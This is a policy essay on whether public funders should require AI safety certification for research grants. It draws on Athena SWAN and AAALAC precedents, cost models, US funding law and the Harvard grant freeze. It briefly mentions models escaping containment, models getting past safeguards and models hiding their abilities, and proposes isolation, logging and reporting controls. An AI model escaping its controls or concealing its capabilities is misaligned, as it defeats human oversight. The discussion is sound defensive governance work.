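A funder without the staff to do its own reviews can rely on another body's certificate. The Athena SWAN charter, launched in 2005, gives British universities and their departments bronze, silver and gold awards for work on gender equality. An applicant analyses its own data on matters such as recruitment and promotion, then writes an action plan. A panel of academics and equality specialists judges both. A silver award requires evidence of progress as well as a plan.

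In 2011, England's National Institute for Health Research (NIHR) announced that it did not expect to shortlist medical schools for certain large grants unless they held at least a silver award. The schools had several years to prepare, because the next big competition for biomedical research centres took place in 2016. In that competition, the NIHR awarded 20 centres £816 million over five years, an average of about £41 million each. A medical school could therefore lose far more money by lacking a silver award than it would spend on applying for one.

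Applications from medical schools rose sharply. *Effect of Athena SWAN funding incentives on women's research leadership* (Ovseiko, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) found that women's shares of mid-level leadership posts and of funding in the centres increased after the announcement.

It is hard to say how much of this the condition caused. Every medical school that wanted the money faced the same rule at the same time, so there was no obvious comparison group. Women's share of medical graduates had been growing for decades, and some of those women would have reached senior posts by then anyway. The centres may also have appointed more women because the announcement drew attention to the problem, in which case the deadline and the money could have mattered more than the award's detailed criteria.

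Applying took considerable work. *Gender equity programmes in academic medicine* (Caffrey, Wyatt and colleagues, 2016) found that women did a disproportionate share of it, which left them less time for the research that leads to promotion. An independent review in March 2020 recommended a simpler process.

NIHR dropped the requirement in September 2020, during a government effort to reduce research bureaucracy. It still expected organisations to show a commitment to equality, but no longer asked for a particular certificate. The stated reason was the administrative burden rather than a finding that the award had failed. NIHR had not tested the requirement against an alternative, so it had little evidence to justify that burden.

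### AAALAC accreditation of animal research

AAALAC International, a private non-profit organisation, accredits animal research programmes around the world. Applicants describe their programme in writing, and specialists in animal research then visit the site, usually every three years. If they find serious problems, AAALAC can give the institution time to correct them, place it on probation, or revoke its accreditation. Accredited institutions pay annual fees, and preparing for a visit takes a lot of staff time.

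American funders differ on whether animal research programmes must be accredited. NIH requires institutions that use its money for animal research to file an assurance of compliance and inspect their own facilities twice a year. It accepts accreditation as supporting evidence, but an institution can submit its latest self-inspection report instead. An institution that loses its accreditation can therefore keep its NIH funding if it still meets NIH's own rules. The Department of Veterans Affairs requires accreditation for its own animal research programmes.

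*Does Accreditation by the Association for Assessment and Accreditation of Laboratory Animal Care International (AAALAC) Ensure Greater Compliance With Animal Welfare Laws?* (Goodman, Chandna and Borch, 2015) used two years of government inspection records to test whether accredited sites follow the law more closely. It found that accredited sites had significantly more violations on average than unaccredited ones, after adjusting for the number of animals at each site. They had more violations involving veterinary care, staff qualifications and the way animals were kept.

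Two of the three authors worked for PETA, which campaigns against animal experiments. That is a reason to read the paper carefully, but not to dismiss government records. A more serious limitation is that the Animal Welfare Act excludes most laboratory rats and mice, so the inspections largely miss the animals scientists use most.

The number of animals is also a poor measure of how complicated a site is. Suppose an inspector checks 50 requirements at a simple site and 200 at one that performs surgery on several species. If both sites fail 1% of the checks, the inspector will record an average of 0.5 violations at the first and two at the second. The second site will look four times worse even though it is equally careful. Accredited sites may also do more difficult research or attract longer inspections, and adjusting for animal numbers would not fully correct for these differences.

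Goodman and colleagues conclude that accreditation does not improve compliance, but a comparison of different sites can't establish that, because the accredited sites might have complied less well without it. To find out, researchers would have to follow institutions before and after they gained accreditation, alongside similar ones that did not apply.

The study gives funders a reason not to treat the certificate as evidence that a site is safer and needs fewer inspections, since government inspectors had found more violations at accredited sites.

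## When certification could be a condition of public AI research funding

The older schemes show that a funder can hold back a grant until a project or an institution has passed a check. Whether it should do this for AI research depends on eight conditions. A rule that doesn't meet all of them will probably do little for safety, or will punish researchers for something they can't control.

| Condition | A test the funder could apply |
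|---|---|
| The funded work carries the risk | A failed safeguard could harm people outside the laboratory |
| A usable standard exists | Two assessors with the same records usually reach the same finding |
| Enough assessors are available | Applicants can get an assessment within three months |
| The recipient needs the money | The support is worth more than certification and its constraints cost |
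| Somebody covers the cost | The funder pays for the assessment separately from the research |
| Small and low-risk projects are exempt | Most applicants fill in one page |
| Recipients can appeal | An independent panel decides within 30 days |
| The rule is insulated from politics | No official can change the criteria or the result for one institution |

### Which research carries the risk

Most publicly funded AI research has little need for a safety certificate. A mathematician studying why neural networks learn, for example, does not need an isolated test machine. The danger comes mainly from projects that let a capable model act, such as experiments with agents that write and run code, tests of whether a model can break into computers, and studies that remove a model's safeguards.

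If a funder copied the threshold of 10²⁵ arithmetic operations from California's AB 1, almost every university project would be exempt. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a training run of that size takes about 7 million chip-hours and costs about $14 million, which a $1 million grant can't cover. Yet a university team can download a capable model and connect it to the internet for almost nothing. The funder should therefore consider what the model can do and what it can access, regardless of who trained it.

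### Standards and assessors for universities

ISO/IEC 42001 would be a poor choice for a university laboratory, because it requires extensive documentation and lets the laboratory set its own level of safety. A funder could already write a shorter standard based on safeguards that an assessor can test. It would require that experimental machines have no working route to the internet, that somebody can stop an experiment at any hour, and that the laboratory keeps its logs and reports any model that gets past a safeguard. The standard should leave out harder questions, such as whether a model is hiding its abilities, until assessors can answer them reliably.

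American agencies already put AI conditions in their grant notices, but for a different purpose. According to *One Bad NOFO?* (2025), a paper on such notices, some conditions make applicants disclose their use of AI, while others discourage or prohibit it. In 2024 the US health department asked applicants for one grant to show familiarity with the safe-AI principles in an executive order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. A standard from an outside body would be less likely to disappear after an election.

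Assessors are harder to find than standards. If 200 universities each needed five assessors for three weeks, that would take about 65 people working full time for a year, in addition to the 150 or so that the largest developers might need. Starting with the 20 universities that run the riskiest experiments would take only six or seven people. A short standard also eases the shortage, because ordinary security auditors can check a network or a log. If an applicant has waited more than three months for an assessor, the funder should release the money for everything except the risky experiments.

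### What the money is worth to the recipient

A funding condition changes what a recipient does only if

value of the support > cost of certification + cost of the constraints.

A grant is worth less than its full amount to a recipient that could find some of the money elsewhere. Suppose a university laboratory would lose a $1 million grant by refusing certification and could replace only $300,000 of it. Refusing would cost the laboratory $700,000. If certification would cost it $100,000, with $10,000 for its share of the assessment and $90,000 from slower experiments, it will accept.

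Suppose the funder offers the same $1 million to a frontier developer. If certification delays one large training run by a week, at a cost of $1 million, the developer loses the value of the grant before it even pays the assessor. It will turn down the money and carry on as before.

Public budgets for AI research are small compared with what the largest AI companies spend. US federal agencies had an estimated $2.36 billion for AI research and development in the 2025 fiscal year, according to the National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026). About a third of this went to the defence department, and $549 million to the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's academic computer science. The FRONTIER Act would apply its strictest duties to companies that have spent at least $10 billion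 on AI over three years. A company that just met that threshold would have spent an average of $3.3 billion a year, more than all the federal agencies together.

Cutting research budgets also weakens the government's influence, because a university that expects its grants to shrink has less reason to pay for a certificate to keep them. For 2026 the White House requested $1.83 billion in the same AI category, although the National Science and Technology Council also gives a figure of $2.8 billion for AI as a whole, apparently counting work in other categories. The request would cut NSF's budget for all computing research by more than half, from $1.96 billion to $836 million. Congress may have decided otherwise.

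Certification as a condition of grants can therefore reach most university laboratories, but it can't replace a law for frontier developers.

### Computing time, contracts and tax credits

Governments also support AI research by providing computers. The White House asked for $1.2 billion for AI supercomputers in its 2027 budget (Buntz, 2026, *The White House just proposed $1.5 trillion for Defense funding*). Access to such machines is valuable to a university that can't afford its own. It is also easy to supervise, because the computing centre can block internet access and stop unsafe jobs itself. An assessor who examines one centre therefore checks an important safeguard for hundreds of projects, although that safeguard no longer applies if a researcher moves an experiment to a rented machine.

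In a research contract, an agency buys specified work and can write precise safety terms for it. Frontier developers may accept terms in a contract that they would refuse in a grant, because a contract can lead to much larger government sales. However, the terms would normally cover the contracted work and might not apply to other research models the developer is running.

Tax credits could matter more to private developers because they grow with spending. If a credit were worth 5% of research spending, a developer that spends $3.3 billion a year would lose $165 million by refusing certification, far more than an assessment costs. A credit that follows fixed rules also leaves officials less room to single out a company they dislike.

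However, a legislature would have to change the tax code, and the tax authority could check only whether a certificate was valid. A company with no taxable profit might gain little from the credit. The money also usually arrives after the research is finished, so losing it would penalise dangerous work rather than stop it.

### One assessment for fifty grants

Suppose a full assessment costs $500,000, within the range that Brundage and colleagues estimate for their lowest level of audit. That would use half of a $1 million grant. The table shows the costs for a university with fifty such grants, each lasting three years. It assumes that a yearly check costs $100,000 and a project review costs $10,000.

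| Arrangement | Cost over three years | Share of the $50 million |
|---|---|---|
| Assess every project separately | $25 million | 50% |
| Certify the university once | $500,000 | 1% |
| Certify it once, with two yearly checks | $700,000 | 1.4% |
| Do the same, and review the ten riskiest projects | $800,000 | 1.6% |

Certifying the university once is much cheaper, but the certificate gives less assurance about any one project. If the assessor examines ten of the fifty projects at random and one has an open route to the internet, the assessor has only a 20% chance of finding it. If five projects have the same fault, the chance of finding at least one rises to 69%. An institutional assessment is therefore good at detecting widespread weaknesses but will probably miss a single careless laboratory. It also can't cover projects that start after the assessor leaves.

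Reviewing the ten riskiest projects costs only another $100,000 and corrects much of this weakness. The funder should pay for both kinds of check on top of the research budget, because a laboratory that has to pay for them out of its grant has a reason to describe its work as harmless.

### Three tiers

The amount of checking should depend on what harm an experiment could do. One possible scheme has three tiers, and an institution moves up as its work becomes riskier.

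| Tier | Work covered | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | Theory, data analysis, and models that can't run code or reach outside systems | One page of factual answers, with random checks |
| Project review | Agents that run code, tests of dangerous abilities, or models with their safeguards removed | A reviewer approves the plan and tests the isolation before the experiment starts |
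| Institutional certification | Several projects that need review, a very capable model that the institution trains itself, or experiments on live outside systems | A full assessment every three years, yearly checks, and project reviews for the riskiest work |

Self-declaration is the weakest tier. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* describes an experiment in which a British research council required applicants for nanoscience funding to submit a register of risks. Most applicants focused on fairly minor risks, such as laboratory safety.

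The form should therefore ask yes-or-no questions about whether the model will be able to run code, whether it could reach the internet, and whether anyone will remove its safeguards. A yes to any of them would move the project to the next tier. The funder could check a random 5% of the forms against the laboratories' computing records.

Factual questions also make it harder to sue an honest applicant under the False Claims Act. A researcher who has tested a machine and found it offline can safely sign a statement saying so, whereas a statement that the research is "responsible" would invite a dispute over what the word means. The Congressional Research Service (2026) describes how the government is now using the Act against what it calls "illegal DEI", meaning diversity programmes it considers unlawful.

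### When payments stop

The funder should publish in advance which events will pause payments. Five seem serious enough:

- The certifier suspends the certificate because of a present danger.
- A laboratory starts work in a higher tier without approval.
- The institution conceals an escape, or fails to report it within 24 hours.
- The institution refuses the assessor access to records without offering a reasonable alternative.
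- The deadline for correcting a serious fault passes.

Funders should not stop payments because of a late form, a delay by the assessor, an unwelcome research result, or anything a researcher says in public.

The pause should apply to the dangerous experiment and its computing costs. PBS's *How U.S. colleges are navigating cuts to grants for research* notes that many graduate students in science live on stipends from federal research grants. Freezing a whole grant over one badly configured machine could leave them without an income, so stipends and salaries should continue for at least 60 days. The funder could extend the pause to the university's other AI grants if the university had lied, or if the failed controls were ones that protected all its laboratories.

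The university would have ten days to appeal to a panel that neither the funder nor the certifier appoints. The panel would decide within 30 days, and the experiment would stay stopped in the meantime. If the panel missed its deadline, the funder would resume all payments except those for the experiment.

### What the US Constitution allows

An American research agency needs authority from Congress to make certification a condition of funding, as the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Funding Conditions* (2026) explains. Courts disagree about how explicit that authority must be. When the Justice Department added an immigration condition to its criminal-justice grants, three federal appeals courts held that it had exceeded its powers, and a fourth held that it had not. Congress could avoid this dispute by clearly authorizing research agencies to set safety conditions. It has given the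 health secretary a similar power over hospitals that take Medicare money.

Even with that power, an agency would have to respect four limits.

| Limit | What the courts require | What it means for certification |
|---|---|---|
| Clear notice | Recipients know the terms and penalties before they accept | The funder publishes the standard before applications open, and applies new editions only to new grants |
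| Relatedness | The condition has a reasonable connection to the purpose of the money | The penalty falls on AI grants and leaves cancer research alone |
| No coercion | States have a real choice to refuse | State universities may be able to use this argument, but private ones probably can't |
| Other constitutional rights | The government doesn't use money to control speech outside the funded programme | The rule covers how laboratories run experiments, and leaves their opinions alone |

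Relatedness is usually easy to satisfy, and the Supreme Court has never struck down a condition for lacking it. But lower courts have objected to some agency rules that put all of a recipient's money from the agency at risk, whatever its purpose. These objections weaken a funder's most powerful penalty. In the earlier example of a laboratory that saves $200,000 by neglecting its isolation, a threat to $400 million of university funding was enough to deter this even if the funder carried it out in only one in 50 discovered cases. If only $50 million of AI grants are at stake, the funder has to carry out the threat in more than one in 25.

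The limit on controlling speech is harder to apply. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Supreme Court let the government bar family-planning projects it funded from using its money to promote abortion, because the organisations running them could still do so separately. In 2013 it ruled that the government could not require organisations fighting HIV to adopt a policy against prostitution as a condition of funding, because the policy would bind them in all their work. By this reasoning, a public funder can require AI agents to run on isolated machines. It probably can't require a university to declare that AI is dangerous, or stop a privately funded professor from publishing criticism of AI safety research.

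In *Landor* (2026), the Supreme Court refused to make prison officials personally pay damages under a funding law, because only their employer had accepted the terms. A funder that wants to penalise individual researchers should therefore have them sign the conditions themselves.

### The Harvard case and other grant disputes

A government can misuse its power over research money. In April 2025 the Trump administration demanded that Harvard audit the viewpoints of its students and staff, close its diversity programmes, and change its hiring and admissions. Harvard refused, and within hours the administration froze $2.2 billion in grants.

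The administration said it was fighting antisemitism. Judge Allison Burroughs noted in the U.S. District Court's *Opinion and Order on Summary Judgment* (2025) that only one of the administration's ten demands concerned antisemitism. She found no sign that officials had weighed the value of any grant or considered whether ending it would help Jewish students. She ruled that the freeze on Harvard's funding was illegal retaliation and imposed unconstitutional conditions. Her *Judgment* (2025) permanently barred the government from cutting Harvard's funding in retaliation for protected speech, or over alleged discrimination unless it followed the procedure in civil-rights law.

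The ruling restored more than $2.6 billion, according to *Appeals court weighs judge’s authority to restore Trump administration funding cuts* (Casey and Thanawala, 2026). The government appealed, and three judges heard the case on 5 October 2026. They seemed sceptical of the government's position, according to *Trump Administration Asks First Circuit to Reinstate Harvard Funding Cuts* (The Harvard Crimson, 2026). The government's lawyer argued that the terms of the grants let it stop payment "for any policy reason", giving the use of lead paint or asbestos as examples. By that argument, the government could also stop payment because a grant recipient lacked an AI certificate.

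Universities that lose a grant may also struggle to get it back. The Congressional Research Service's *Litigation Over the Trump Administration's Grant Terminations* (2026) describes a divided Supreme Court decision of August 2025 about cancelled NIH grants. Under Justice Barrett's deciding opinion, researchers must challenge the policy in an ordinary federal court and seek the money in a separate claims court, perhaps one after the other. A year later, an appeals court blocked a mass freeze of Biden-era grants but said agencies can't be forced to pay them out, according to Guillén's *Appeals court blocks Trump's mass freeze on Biden-era grants* (2026). A laboratory could lose its staff long before it won such a case, so a certification scheme needs its own fast appeals process.

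On 29 May 2026 the White House budget office proposed new rules for federal grants. The American Hospital Association says the rules would eliminate existing appeals and let agencies change or end awards as their priorities shift (Singh, 2026, *US schools, research advocates urge withdrawal of proposed rule on federal grants*). Political appointees would have the final say on research grants (Vergano, 2026, *White House proposes new rules giving political appointees final say*). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, says the change is needed because fewer proposals now aim at groundbreaking ideas, and that NSF awards will still depend on merit (Scientific American, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). The rules were still a proposal on 7 December, when *Proposed OMB rule would upend scientific research, experts say* (McLean, 2026)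 reported warnings that they would undercut peer review.

American federal funding therefore does not reliably meet the last two conditions, and it would clearly fail them if the government adopted these rules. Adding a certification requirement now would give officials one more way to punish a university they disliked. Congress could reduce this risk by copying the procedure in civil-rights law. Before an agency can end funding over discrimination, it has to notify the university, seek voluntary compliance, offer a formal hearing, report to Congress and wait 30 days. An AI rule could require the same steps before an agency ends a grant, but let the certifier's finding pause a dangerous experiment immediately. Funders elsewhere, such as Horizon Europe, could require certification without waiting for Congress to act.

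### Effects on universities

Academics may object that certification threatens their freedom even without political interference. A certifier could treat a controversial subject as unsafe, or researchers might avoid the subject to escape review. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Speech-Related Conditions on Federal Funding in the University Context* argues that vague terms such as "balance of perspectives" leave universities unsure how to comply and open to selective enforcement. "Responsible AI" is just as vague. The best protection is to certify only how a laboratory runs its experiments, not what it studies or concludes. Edwards (2025), a law professor, calls American doctrine on funding and speech a "quagmire", so universities would be unwise to rely on the courts alone to enforce that distinction.

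Scientists would still lose some freedom. A scientist who wants to test an agent on the open internet would need permission and might not get it. That restriction is reasonable where the experiment could harm people who never agreed to take part. Biologists are similarly not free to pick whatever containment level they like.

One practical objection to requiring certification is the paperwork, which led England's health-research funder to drop its Athena SWAN requirement. If 1,000 applicants each spend two hours on a declaration, the total is 2,000 hours, a little over one person's working year. Preparing for certification at 200 hours each would take them more than 100 working years. A funder should ask every applicant for the declaration and require the longer checks only of those it selects for funding. It should also measure how long these checks take and drop any that find nothing useful.

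Certification would also favour rich universities. A $500,000 assessment would cost 1% of a $50 million portfolio of grants, but 25% of a $2 million one. If ten small universities with $2 million each ran their risky experiments at one shared computing centre, the same assessment would cost 2.5% of their combined grants. Sharing a centre and having the funder pay for the assessment directly would remove most of the disadvantage, though a large university would still find it easier to employ someone who knows how to deal with assessors.

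The remaining worry is that a certification requirement will push dangerous research to private funders. If the requirement covers every AI experiment at a university that takes public money, as the NIH Guidelines do for genetic research, professors couldn't avoid it by switching to a private funder, though they could do so by moving to an employer that takes no public money.

Suppose public money supports 100 risky projects, each with a 1% chance of a serious accident. Requiring certification as a condition of funding halves the risk for projects that stay, but doubles it for any that leave for a less careful company. If ten leave, the expected number of accidents still falls from 1 to 0.65. If more than a third leave, it rises above 1. Nobody knows how many would leave, so a funder should start with a few universities and track where their researchers and projects go.
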